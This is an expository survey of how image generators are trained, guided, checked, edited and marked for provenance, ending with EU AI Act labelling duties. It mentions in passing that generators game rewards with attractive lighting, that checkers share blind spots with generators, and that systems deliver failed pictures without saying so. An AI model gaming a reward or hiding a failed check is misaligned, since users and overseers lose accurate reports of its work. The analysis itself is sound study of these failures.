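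One proposal is to use real photographs as the preferred images in preference training. To make the rejected images, a weak image model redraws the most noticeable part of each photograph, usually making it look worse or match the caption less well. With 512 such pairs, two generators reached automatic scores comparable to those from ordinary preference training. This method means the preferred images are no longer limited by the quality of generated ones, but it introduces another aesthetic bias, because the photographs came from professional photography sites and the researchers kept the more colourful ones. A generator trained on them may learn to make images look glossy even when the prompt calls for something plain, such as a simple café poster.

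Reward training can also increase diversity. Han and colleagues discuss T2I-R1, which trains a model to write a plan before it generates an image. When training rewarded only the image generation stage, the Vendi score, which measures how varied a set of images is, fell from 6.98 to 6.26. When training rewarded both stages together, the score rose to 8.20. The reward models were the same, so the loss of diversity depends partly on which decisions the training can change. A model that plans can vary the scene and still score well on the reward.

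### A critic that likes sunsets

Written feedback can pass a critic's stylistic biases to the generator, even when the critic correctly identifies the mistake. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of training in which a vision-language model criticises an image and rewrites the prompt. In one example, the user asks for "four brown monkeys" and the image shows three. The critic's new prompt asks for four, but adds that they are "sitting together on a mossy log, lit by warm, golden sunset light".

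A copy of the generator, called the teacher, receives the critic's revised prompt. The student receives only the user's prompt and learns to match the teacher's predictions. It therefore learns to generate four monkeys, a log and a sunset when the prompt says "four brown monkeys". The critic can hardly avoid adding something, because the user's prompt already says "four" and correcting only the mistaken part would leave it unchanged. With an ordinary critic, 59 to 74 per cent of revisions added a setting or lighting that the user had not requested.

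To measure how such habits spread, Li and colleagues instructed the critic to put sunset light in every revision. Training raised the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's test images with sunset light from 2.2 to 82.1 per cent. The share was still 75.5 per cent when the critic was asked to be more restrained. This test was deliberately extreme, but weak habits can grow too. In one run with an ordinary critic, warm light appeared in 4.5 per cent of the revisions and sunsets in 25.9 per cent of the resulting images.

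The researchers' solution, Hindsight Twins, uses two versions of the critic's prompt. One, x⁺, asks for four monkeys on the log at sunset. The other, x⁻, asks for three monkeys on the same log in the same light, which describes the mistake. On failed images, the student's target is

$$v^{\star} = v(x) + 2\lambda s\,\big[v(x^{+}) - v(x^{-})\big],$$

where v is the direction the teacher predicts for each prompt, x is the user's own prompt, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset are in both versions, so they largely cancel, and what remains is the difference between three and four. The factor s gives more weight to high noise levels, where the layout forms.

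With this target, only 2.4 per cent of images had sunset light under the same critic. The generator's GenEval 2 score rose from 19.6 to 30.7 with the ordinary critic and to 30.2 with the sunset critic. Qwen-Image-2512 improved from 33.9 to 45.3, but the smaller FLUX.2-klein gained only 1.9 points, less than it did with a rival method.

GenEval 2 doesn't penalise unrequested sunsets, so a developer who looked only at that score could have missed that the model was adding them. Li and colleagues found the problem by counting sunsets separately. Random errors did less harm than a consistent preference. When they replaced half of the critiques with ones written for other prompts, the score fell only from 30.9 to 28.4.

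### More specific rewards

Checking each requirement separately makes it harder for a model to earn a high reward with attractive lighting. DeepSeek-R1 took this approach to text problems with checkable answers. Its developers avoided learned reward models for those problems because of reward hacking, and rewarded an early version only for correct answers and the required format. Images also have parts that can be checked, but adding the results into one number discards information. If a prompt asks for cups on a particular side of a blue plate, an image with correct cups and a green plate can get the same total as one with a blue plate and the cups on the wrong side.

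CAST keeps the checks separate. Its training prompts come from graphs of objects, attributes, counts and relations, so each requirement has its own question. A vision-language model estimates how likely each correct answer is for every image in a group, and the method computes an advantage A_k for requirement k. It also takes a map from the same model's attention, which gives a weight w_{k,p} to each small patch p of the image. The patch's total is

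$$M_p = \sum_k A_k\, w_{k,p}.$$

If the cups are better than the group's average and the plate is worse, training reinforces the steps that produced the patches around the cups and discourages the steps that produced the plate. Yu and Lu add randomness only during an early part of generation. They found that the main layout was in place after 11 to 21 per cent of the process, depending on the model, and that randomness added later could only disturb it.

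On prompts that the original generators still failed, CAST improved 1.93 to 3.07 times as much as Flow-GRPO did with a single combined score and the same training budget. Overall image quality also rose on a separate benchmark. The attention maps are the less certain part of the design, because a model's attention to a patch doesn't prove that the patch contains the object.

Xian and colleagues remove the effect of visual appeal in another way. They pair one image with two captions, the original and one that a language model has altered, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". The DPO loss then trains the generator to assign the image a higher likelihood under the original caption. Since the image is the same in both cases, its visual appeal can't affect which caption is preferred. The researchers report better agreement with prompts and higher preference scores than with ordinary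 DPO, though only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. The method also depends on the original captions being correct.

### Testing outside the training score

More specific rewards still need an independent test. CAST trains with GenEval 2's scoring method and then measures its gain on hard prompts with GenEval 2. The test prompts are new, but any errors the scoring method misses will go undetected in both training and testing. Motion-R1, a generator of human movement that Han and colleagues discuss, has a similar problem. Its score on a standard measure of agreement with the text rose from 0.644 to 0.818 when the reward training included step-by-step plans of the movements, but the similarity rewards used the same encoders as the measure. Adding those rewards also made the movements generated for a given prompt less varied.

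Li and colleagues provide a better check of Hindsight Twins. A judge model from a different family also found improvements in all three generators. The researchers also used two benchmarks that were not part of the training, the original GenEval and OneIG-Bench, which has more detailed scenes. Qwen-Image-2512 gained 3.4 points on the original GenEval and 1.2 on OneIG-Bench, compared with 11.4 on new GenEval 2 prompts. The smaller gains give a more cautious idea of what a user with other prompts might notice. They don't mean that most of the progress was illusory, because the scales differ and a starting score of 82.9 on OneIG-Bench left less room to improve.

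Han and colleagues recommend comparing the original and trained generators on the same new prompts, using the training reward, a separate score and judgments from people who don't know which generator made each output. Those people should also see several images per prompt, because a generator that has lost variety can still produce one excellent image.

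## Guiding, checking and correcting outputs during generation

A café owner can't retrain an image generator, but her software can still change how it makes each picture. It can give her prompt more influence, plan the picture before drawing it, make several versions and choose one, or repair a version that fails a check. These methods all require extra computation for every picture, whereas a developer does the training once.

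### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one diffusion network to predict noise both with a request and without one, by deleting the request from some of the training examples. At each sampling step, the software runs the network both ways and combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+w)\,\hat{\varepsilon}(y_s, s, x) - w\,\hat{\varepsilon}(y_s, s, \varnothing).$$

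Here ∅ is an empty request and w is the guidance strength. The result is the ordinary prediction plus w times the difference that the request made, so a larger w exaggerates the request's effect. (Many programs use a scale equal to 1 + w, so a scale of 5 means w = 4.)

This approximately samples from

$$p_w(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\; p(x \mid y)^{w},$$

where p(x|y) is how strongly a picture suggests the request. The formula is the tilted distribution from reward training, with log p(x|y) as the reward and 1/w in place of β, and it has a similar side effect on variety.

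Suppose a generator given the prompt "a café menu" produces chalkboards, printed cards and handwritten pages, and these suggest the words "café menu" in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2.

| w | Chalkboard | Printed card | Handwritten page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 75.6% | 21.3% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 85.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

All three are good menus, but the handwritten ones almost disappear. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes this suppression of rarer outputs as systematic. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance weight on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 reduced the variety of its images, and better starting noise recovered some of that variety at every setting. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) states that high guidance weights also often cause oversaturated colours and unrealistic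 artefacts.

The same exaggeration can correct errors. Suppose 40 per cent of pictures put two red cups on the requested side of a blue plate, and the prompt is twice as likely given those pictures as given the rest. A guidance weight of w = 4 then raises their share to 91 per cent. But if the network's predictions barely differ between "left of" and "right of", guidance has too little difference to exaggerate and won't correct the cups' position.

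### Planning and drafting

A language model can plan a picture by rewriting the prompt, and this more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on GenOlympiad. Text still leaves most objects' positions unspecified, so some systems plan a layout that gives each object a box. Others make a draft picture, which a model can compare with the prompt before drawing the final version.

In *DraCo* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the open model BAGEL first draws a draft of 384 by 384 pixels. It then describes the draft in words, compares it with the prompt and writes a correction. For the prompt "a white orange", the draft shows an orange-coloured orange, and the correction is to change its colour. Finally, BAGEL draws a high-resolution picture from the prompt, the draft and the correction.

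The last step uses only a high-level encoding of the draft. When Jiang and colleagues added an encoding that keeps fine detail, the GenEval score fell from 0.86 to 0.84, apparently because the final image followed the draft too closely, including its mistakes.

DraCo requires training because the original BAGEL ignored correct instructions or drew an entirely new picture. The researchers trained it on more than 240,000 examples and report that its GenEval score rose from 0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 for BAGEL with written planning. However, their table gives BAGEL identical scores in all six categories with and without written planning, and those scores average 0.82, so the true gain may be closer to 0.04 than 0.08. DraCo's counting score, 0.81, was no higher than BAGEL's. On the harder GenEval++, drafts raised the overall score from 0.37 to 0.40, while written planning lowered it to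 0.35.

### Correcting a picture while it forms

AnchorSteer, from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, needs no training and intervenes before and during the removal of noise.

Before generation, the software adjusts an image until CLIP rates it as very similar to the prompt. The result has roughly the right content but looks badly distorted, so the diffusion model refines it over 400 steps. The software then adds noise and starts generation from the result. Wang and colleagues describe this starting point as ordinary random noise, but it can help only if it retains some trace of the image.

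At each generation step, the software estimates what the finished picture will look like. A vision-language model lists what is missing and what shouldn't be there. The software goes back to a slightly noisier state, using the guidance formula with the unwanted content in place of the empty prompt, which pushes the picture away from that content. It then removes the noise again with the missing content added to the prompt. When SDXL was drawing two giraffes for "a horse and a giraffe", these corrections replaced one with a horse within the first eight steps.

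AnchorSteer raised SDXL's GenEval score from 55.9 to 63.4. The counting score rose from 30.3 to 52.5, but the position score rose only from 11.0 to 17.8. HunyuanDiT, another older generator, improved from 68.3 to 72.5. Unlike stronger guidance, AnchorSteer slightly increased the variety of SDXL's images, but each image took 68.5 seconds instead of 3.7. In the same comparison, a version of SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO scored 60.7 at the original speed, so anyone who can use a retrained model can get much of the improvement without slower generation.

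DraCo and AnchorSteer start from different generators, so their gains aren't directly comparable. DraCo checks once, on a complete draft, while AnchorSteer checks 50 times on estimates that are blurry at first. AnchorSteer suits someone with an existing diffusion model and time to spare, and DraCo suits a developer who can train a model to follow its own corrections.

### Choosing among several candidates

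The simplest way to use a checker is to generate candidates until it accepts one. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates are correct, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of correct ones and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so about 69 per cent of accepted candidates (18 of 26) are correct.

In general, if p is the share of candidates that are correct, and the checker accepts a share a of correct ones and b of wrong ones, then

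$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept a picture, but they don't make the accepted picture more likely to be correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make the same argument about generated code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Incomplete tests pass some faulty programs, and once the researchers counted the harm of accepting these programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

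Reducing wrong acceptances helps most here. Halving them would raise the share of delivered pictures that are correct from 69 to 82 per cent, while accepting every correct picture would raise it only to 71. The result also depends on the generator. If only 5 per cent of its candidates are correct, as might happen with a long list of requirements, the original checker delivers a correct picture 32 per cent of the time.

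#### When the generator and the checker share a blind spot

The calculation assumes that the checker is equally good at catching every kind of error. But a vision-language model may confuse left and right for much the same reasons as the generator. Suppose some of the wrong candidates have an error that the checker can't detect, so it accepts them 90 per cent of the time, as it does correct ones.

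| Share of wrong candidates in the blind spot | Wrong pictures accepted, out of 80 | Accepted pictures that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 69% |
| A quarter | 24 | 43% |
| Half | 40 | 31% |
| All | 72 | 20% |

In the last row, the checker does no better than picking a candidate at random. A developer who measured the 10 per cent error rate on a different generator's mistakes would still expect 69 per cent.

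Using one model for several jobs increases this risk. *COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to set up the image-generation software, check the picture against a list of requirements and decide what to change. If the model misreads the prompt, it can make the same mistake when it checks the result. The system delivers the attempt with the highest score, which is 0.6 times the share of requirements met plus 0.4 times the quality rating divided by 10. A picture that meets five of six requirements with a quality of 9 out of 10 scores 0.86, while one that meets all six with a quality of 5 scores 0.80, so the system would deliver the first picture even though the cups are on the wrong side.

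The approach can still help considerably. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling the generator z-image-turbo, the GenEval 2 score rose from 41.9 to 62.0. With the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, it rose only from 32.8 to 36.2. The smaller gain could be due to poor checking, poor corrections or both.

### EPIC: edit or start again

Choosing among finished pictures wastes the ones that are nearly right. EPIC, the system that Mun and colleagues developed, also repairs them:

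1. A language model turns the prompt into a fixed list of conditions about objects, counts, attributes, positions, the setting, visible text and anything that must be absent. A program looks for problems, such as a condition about an object that isn't on the list, and asks the model to review the list if it finds any.
2. The language model also writes up to eight rewordings of the prompt, and the generator draws a picture from one of them.
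3. Separate tools check the conditions. A detector counts objects, a program compares their positions, and an image-text model scores colours and materials. Each condition comes out as satisfied, uncertain or violated.
4. If every condition is satisfied, EPIC delivers the picture. For some kinds of condition that keep failing, a vision-language model can overrule the tools, but not on counts or on left and right.
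5. Otherwise, EPIC edits the picture or draws a new one from another rewording, then checks again. It stops after 32 runs of the image model.

In the last step, EPIC either edits the picture or starts again, depending on the fault. If the owner's picture has one red cup instead of two, EPIC uses the editor to add a cup. If the plate is green and the counts are right, it uses the editor to change the colour. If the cups are on the wrong side, it starts again, because moving them would change the whole layout. It also starts again when an edit makes no progress.

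Because the list never changes, a mistaken judgement about one picture can't change the conditions EPIC checks in the next. But a condition missing from the list is never added. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the list complete for 97.6 per cent of GenEval 2 prompts, but for only 73.5 per cent of the more varied prompts in DrawBench.

#### What EPIC gains and costs

| Method | GenEval 2 score | Image-model runs | Seconds per prompt |
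|---|---|---|---|
| One picture from FLUX.2-klein | 34.2 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Best of 32 pictures | 41.6 | 32 | 153 |
| RAISE, an earlier correction system | 52.2 | 19.8 | 718 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 | 176 |

EPIC takes about 41 times as long as generating a single picture and needs two more graphics processors to run the language model. On prompts with ten elements, its score rises from 17 to 48, which means many long requests still fail. Accuracy on counts improves from 58 to 85 per cent, but accuracy on actions, such as one animal chasing another, rises only from 38 to 42 per cent.

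Mun and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which mattered. Without the rewordings, the score fell to 59.7. When a vision-language model replaced the separate checking tools, the score fell to 63.7. Choosing the next condition and action at random still gave 65.9, so the rules for when to edit account for a fairly small part of the gain.

Judged against GPT-5.6 Sol, the checking tools were right about 91.7 per cent of the conditions they marked as satisfied, but they detected only 61.8 per cent of all satisfied conditions. If these errors were independent, a correct picture with six conditions would pass all six checks about 6 per cent of the time. The real figure should be higher, because several checks use the same detections and the vision-language model can overrule some of them. Even so, EPIC probably replaces pictures that were already correct in many of its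 runs.

The benefit is also much less certain for ordinary requests. On 600 natural-language prompts from UniGenBench++, EPIC scored 83.3 per cent, compared with 81.1 for a single picture, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Volunteers who compared its pictures on DrawBench had no clear preference either. A system like this is therefore most useful when someone has a list of countable requirements and can wait three minutes for the result.

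### Drawing through code

A program can meet some requirements exactly, because it stores them as numbers and characters. In the owner's chart of soup sales, code could use the number of bowls sold both to set each bar's length, at five pixels per bowl, and to print its label, so the two would always match. Lentil's 75 bowls would get a 375-pixel bar labeled "75". To put a cup to the left of a plate, the code only has to make the cup's right edge come before the plate's left edge.

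Code is also easier to check than a finished picture. *GeoSVG-RL* (2026) trains a model to plan a diagram before writing it in SVG, a text format for shapes. The plan records each box's position, size and label, and which boxes the lines connect. A checker can compare the code directly with this plan, without recognising anything in an image. The finished picture still needs checking, because a long label can run over its neighbour. If the plan contains an error, such as a wrong price, code that follows the plan exactly will repeat it.

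Pictures drawn with code look less natural. Steam, fur and the shadow under a bowl are hard to describe as a manageable set of shapes, and in GenOlympiad, GPT-6 Astra's coded pictures scored lower for looks than those from the leading image generators. Several systems therefore use both code and an image generator, and the order in which they use them matters.

*Editable Visual Design* (2026) uses code to assemble the final design. An image model supplies separate pieces without text, such as a background or a single object, and a language model arranges them on a web page with real text. No image model redraws the letters, so the price stays as typed, and the owner can change it later. But crisp web text may look out of place on a photographed chalkboard.

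*GenClaw* (2026) uses code to sketch the layout, then an image model to turn the sketch into a realistic picture. *CoCo* (2026) also runs code to make a draft with the text in place, then edits the draft into the final image. It reports substantial improvements on tests of structured pictures and long text. Finishing with an image model can give chalk letters a natural texture, but the model may also change the letters, so the final picture needs checking again.

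### When to report failure

A system that limits the number of attempts will sometimes use them all without producing a candidate that passes the check. With the checker from the earlier example and four candidates per request, this happens about 30 per cent of the time. Only 2.7 per cent of rejected candidates are correct, so even a perfect choice among the four would yield a correct one only about 10 per cent of the time. If the system then delivers a rejected picture at random without telling the user that it failed the check, the share of delivered pictures that are correct falls from 69 to 49 per cent.

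When EPIC reaches its limit, it returns its best attempt but records it as "budget exhausted" rather than accepted. The person receiving the picture needs that information too, along with a list of the conditions that failed and those the tools couldn't decide. A best attempt with such a list is useful when the fault is easy to see and fix, such as a yellow bowl instead of a white one. The system should withhold the picture and report failure when a fault could mislead someone who can't spot it, such as a wrong price or a reversed arrow in a safety diagram. It should do the same when software will publish the picture without anyone looking at it.

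Kalai and colleagues' rule for when a language model should guess can also set a threshold for delivering pictures that pass a check. If a wrong poster does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, delivering a poster is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c), which is 75 per cent for c = 3. A poster that the example checker accepts has only a 69 per cent chance of being correct, so the owner should approve it before it goes on the café's website.

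## Trustworthiness and fitness for a given use

How accurate a generated picture has to be depends on its use. Steam that curls in an impossible way is acceptable in a café's soup advertisement, but one wrong bar in a sales chart could lead a company's board to a bad decision. The use also determines who can catch a mistake. The table gives plausible requirements for three uses.

| | Advertisement for a soup night | Sales chart for a board | Heart diagram for medical students |
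|---|---|---|---|
| What must be right | The date, the price and the look of the soup | Every value, label and scale, and any claim in the headline | The structures, their labels and the direction of blood flow |
| What can vary | The setting, light and crockery | Colours and fonts | Drawing style, and details the course doesn't need |
| Tolerable error rate | Nine drafts in ten can fail if the tenth is good, but the printed date and price must be right | About one wrong value in 8,000 | One finished diagram in 1,000 |
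| Who checks | The owner, by eye | An analyst or a program, using the source data | An anatomist |
| What happens on failure | She generates another, or reprints | The analyst withholds the chart, or sends the board a correction | The teacher withdraws it and tells everyone who learned from it |

These rates are rough judgements about harm, not industry standards. The rate for the board is strict because its papers contain many facts. Ten charts with 40 values each contain 400 values, and a 95 per cent chance that all of them are right requires an error rate below one in 7,800.

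The generator doesn't have to reach that rate alone. If it gets a share e of the values wrong and a checker catches a share d of those errors, a share e(1 − d) of the values will still be wrong. With an analyst who catches 99 per cent of errors, the generator can therefore get one value in 78 wrong. Students using a diagram to learn what a heart looks like can't check its labels. If nobody else does, and the generator independently gets each of 12 labels right 99 per cent of the time, about 11 per cent of the diagrams will have at least one wrong label. A system that can't confirm a label should leave it blank, just as a language model should sometimes answer "I don't know".

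Fitness also depends on the audience. Leaving the smaller vessels out of the diagram may help a first-year student but mislead a trainee surgeon. In *From Fluent to Useful*, Mondal (2026) argues that generators still fail at such tasks because they don't model the content's purpose or audience. One of Mondal's systems uses critics designed to distinguish a deliberate simplification from an omission or a hallucination.

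### Tests built from real work

Some recent benchmarks use tasks more like the ones people do at work. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,600 requests to generate or edit images, spread evenly over six subjects. Three people rated each result for relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, coherence and freedom from visual flaws. Coherence covers logical errors, such as a chart titled "growth" that shows falling values.

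On a scale from 0 to 1, artworks and photorealistic pictures averaged about 0.78 across the 14 models, while screenshots and information graphics averaged about 0.55. The models were therefore closer to being fit for the advertisement than for the board. Some pie charts didn't add up to 100 per cent, and some receipts had totals that didn't match the items. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

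The overall score averages the four ratings, so a sharp, attractive chart that makes no logical sense can still score higher than the typical information graphic in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the images, and overall its ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's ratings agreed with one another. But it rated images with unreadable text and misaligned layouts too highly, and those flaws matter a lot in a chart.

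*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 prompts covering 17 fields of application, written with the help of professional artists and designers. A judge model checks each image on up to 56 criteria and grades each criterion as fail (0), pass (60) or excellent (100). Graduates of art academies labelled more than 130,000 examples to train the judge. Of 18 generators, GPT Image 2 scored highest, with 64.7 on the Chinese prompts and 65.2 on the English ones.

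GPT Image 2 scored above 90 for graphic design, but no generator scored above 20.9 for "anatomical fidelity". Since a pass is worth 60, even the best generator passed on at most 35 per cent of the relevant images. These low scores may not apply to the heart diagram, because the benchmark doesn't count anatomical fidelity as part of real-world fidelity and may instead be measuring how well a generator draws bodies in ordinary pictures. A medical school would need a separate test graded by anatomists.

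Alibaba publishes this benchmark and makes the Qwen image generators. Its Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came fifth, so the benchmark does not obviously favour Alibaba's own models, and the judge's ranking closely matched that of human experts (rank correlations of 0.92 in Chinese and 0.90 in English). But a Qwen language model helped draft the prompts, and the judge is also a Qwen model. Li and colleagues recommend using the scores to improve generators, but the benchmark would not be an independent test of a generator trained on its scores.

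Neither benchmark tests whether a system can get the right numbers from a large workbook, which is what a board mainly needs. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AI agents that make charts by writing code. Its 260 tasks are built from material people had posted on sites such as ExcelForum and Kaggle. When an agent creates or adapts a chart, half its score comes from comparing the plotted data with a correct table, and half from a judge model using a checklist written by experts. When an agent repairs a chart, it is scored only on whether the repair succeeds.

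| Task | Number of tasks | Best agent | Its score (%) | People's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a spreadsheet chart | 50 | Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 81 |
| Repair a faulty chart | 50 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 88 |
| Build a dashboard of several charts | 30 | GLM-4.7 | 38 | 87 |
| Adapt a chart to new data | 80 | Gemini 3 Pro | 51 | 82 to 88 |
| Clarify a vague request, then draw the chart | 50 | Grok 4 | 40 | 80 |

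The figures for people are rough, because only ten people took part and they graded one another's work. There are also newer versions of the models the agents used. Still, no agent came close to being fit for unsupervised work on board papers.

Inaccurate data accounted for more than half the errors in new spreadsheet charts, even though code can draw a bar to exactly the right length. Gemini 3 Pro's data matched only 37 per cent of the cells in the correct tables. Many mistakes therefore happen before any drawing, when the agent selects and combines figures from workbooks that average more than 11,000 rows. The owner could check her six soups against her original list, but an analyst who compared the chart only with the agent's summary table would miss mistakes in the data. Clarification didn't guarantee success either, as GPT-5.2's most common failure on vague requests was to find out what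 the user wanted and then not deliver it.

### Editing without changing the rest

If the café owner asks an image-editing model to change the price on her finished poster from £6 to £7, she expects everything else to stay the same. She will check the price, so she could easily miss a change to the date.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausibility*, measured both parts of this requirement on charts, web pages, slides and vector graphics. They changed one property in the source code, such as a colour or a font size, and rendered the file again to get the exact picture that a perfect editor would produce. The editors under test received only the original picture and an instruction. Let Q_before and Q_after be the shares of pixels in the target area that match the correct picture before and after the edit. Apart from a check that gives no credit for trivial changes, the fidelity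 score is

$$F = 100\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{Q_{\text{after}}-Q_{\text{before}}}{1-Q_{\text{before}}}\right).$$

A preservation score measures how many pixels outside the area to be edited still match the original. An editor that returns the picture untouched gets 0 for fidelity and 100 for preservation. FLUX.1-Kontext came fairly close, with 3.8 and 91.6. GPT-Image-2, the best of the 11 editors, scored 37.1 and 84.5. Some of its lost preservation may be slight colour shifts that nobody would notice. Its fidelity score is more worrying, because it means even the best editor usually fell well short of the exact change requested.

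Some image-editing models generate an entirely new image instead of modifying the original. In *ImagenWorld*, OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit did this in 17 per cent of edits, compared with 0.6 per cent for IC-Edit, which specialises in local changes.

Damage also builds up over several edits, because many editors regenerate the whole picture each time. In *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), each request to Google's Nano Banana named one panel of a comic page, but noise spread across the whole page and grew with every round. *Banana100* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro's pictures visibly deteriorate after about five to ten rounds. BRISQUE, an automatic quality score in which lower is better, didn't reflect this and improved from 34.1 for a clean picture to −9.8 for a noisy one after 20 rounds. *MTEdit* (2026) found that quality drifted over eight edits in most of the editors it compared,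 including closed commercial ones.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* suggests marking the area that shouldn't change and copying it back from the earlier version. This would fully protect the date on the poster, but it works less well if the owner adds a candle, because the candlelight should change the shadows elsewhere. When checking an edit, *Agent Banana* (2026) also measures the unedited regions separately, because a similarity score for the whole picture penalises the requested change as much as accidental damage.

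### Readers who didn't write the prompt

In July 2026, Alibaba demonstrated that its Qwen-Image-3.0 generator could draw pages full of small text. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text* describes examples including a simulated newspaper page and a page from an invented mathematics paper, with theorems, proofs and multi-line formulas. Like the realistic photograph of a meeting that never happened, both pages follow the request but could mislead someone who finds them later. The mathematics page is labelled "Fake PDF" in its header, but anyone could crop out the header or omit the label from the prompt.

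A more capable generator can be less trustworthy to such a reader because its fakes contain fewer clues, even though it is a more dependable tool for the person writing the prompt. Suppose 5 per cent of the newspaper pages seen online are fake, and readers never mistake a real page for a fake one. If readers spot 80 per cent of the fakes by their garbled letters, about 1 per cent of the pages they accept as real are fake. If they spot only 10 per cent of a better generator's fakes, the figure rises to about 4.5 per cent.

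Even simple fakes can cause harm. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues warn that customers could alter photographs of delivered food to claim refunds, or fabricate receipts. The café owner, who uses the same technology to make her posters, could lose money to this kind of fraud.

### What provenance marks establish

Marking files with their origin is a better way to protect readers than making generators worse at rendering text, which would also spoil posters made for honest purposes. For pictures, video and sound, Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) describes C2PA as the most common standard for cryptographic records inside a file. The software that makes a picture attaches a record of how it did so and a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents), then signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching certificate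 to check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

Google DeepMind's SynthID puts a watermark in the content itself, through tiny changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. Text watermarks nudge a language model's choice of words. In a simplified version, a secret key selects half the vocabulary to favour at each step. Ordinary text would use favoured words about 50 per cent of the time, and watermarked text perhaps 60 per cent. A watermarked text of 500 words would then have 300 favoured words instead of 250, about 4.5 standard deviations above chance. In 50 words, the excess is only 1.4 standard deviations, which is weak evidence of a watermark.

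A valid mark is evidence of where a file came from, not of whether its content is true. A correct sales chart and the invented mathematics paper could carry the same kind of mark. A signed photograph of last year's flood is genuine, but it misleads readers if it appears under a headline about this year's. A missing mark also proves little, because someone may have removed it or used a generator that doesn't add one.

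ChannelNews' *AI Act* warns that signed records can disappear when people export, convert, screenshot or repost a file. Watermarks in pictures should last longer, and Infostart reports that detectors can still find them after cropping, resizing, compression or a screenshot. Text watermarks are more fragile. Infostart reports that they effectively vanish if someone rewrites the sentences a little, translates them into another language and back, or runs them through another language model. In the simplified example, replacing half the words at random would leave about 275 favoured words, or 2.2 standard deviations above chance, which would be poor grounds for accusing a student of cheating.

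Neither article gives detection rates, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test would provide. In such a test, researchers would mark thousands of files, handle them as people ordinarily do, and count how many marks were lost and how many unmarked files were wrongly identified as marked.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these marks compulsory. It divides the duties between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* sets out the main ones:

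- Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form that allows detection. The marks have to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, though the disclosure can be unobtrusive in obvious satire, fiction or art.
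- Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
- Deployers must tell people when they are using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one extension. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act. The law firm Steptoe says that providers of generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and that nobody has to label content made before 2 August.

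A voluntary code of practice gives companies a standard way to comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. Because no single method is enough, the code calls for providers to use at least two layers of marking, a signed record and an invisible watermark. It also includes a commitment, quoted by the media standards body IPTC, to keep existing metadata marks where feasible when an AI system transforms a marked file. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

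Some readers who need the visible labels may still not see them. If Qwen-Image-3.0 is available in the EU, its provider must add machine-readable marks to the invented mathematics page. But the page may not count as a deepfake, because the Act defines deepfakes as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic, and the paper never existed. The law also does not cover people who post the page for purely personal reasons. A reader might then have only the machine-readable marks, which are useless without a detector.

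### Are users responsible, or developers?

One could object that trustworthiness is the user's responsibility, not a property to demand of models. People can forge receipts with a pen, and nobody blames the pen's manufacturer. The user knows what a picture is for, has the data it should match and decides whether to publish it. A developer can't foresee every use, and a model can't be responsible for anything because it is neither a person nor a company.

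Users can take responsibility only for what they can check or control. A customer who sends in a doctored photograph of soup is to blame for the fraud, and a café owner can check the price on her poster. But she can't measure how often an image-editing model changes dates by accident, or build a watermark into someone else's model. A developer can do both once for all its users. Someone who reads a fake newspaper page had no part in making it and depends on what the developer and the user did earlier. Article 50 of the EU AI Act accordingly requires the provider to mark the output and the deployer to disclose certain uses of it.

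The same division of responsibility makes sense for unintended errors. A medical school that uses generated diagrams has to have an anatomist check them. The developer should publish error rates for that kind of diagram so the school can judge how much checking is needed. A developer that advertises its generator for medical teaching takes on more responsibility, because it is claiming that the output is fit for that use.
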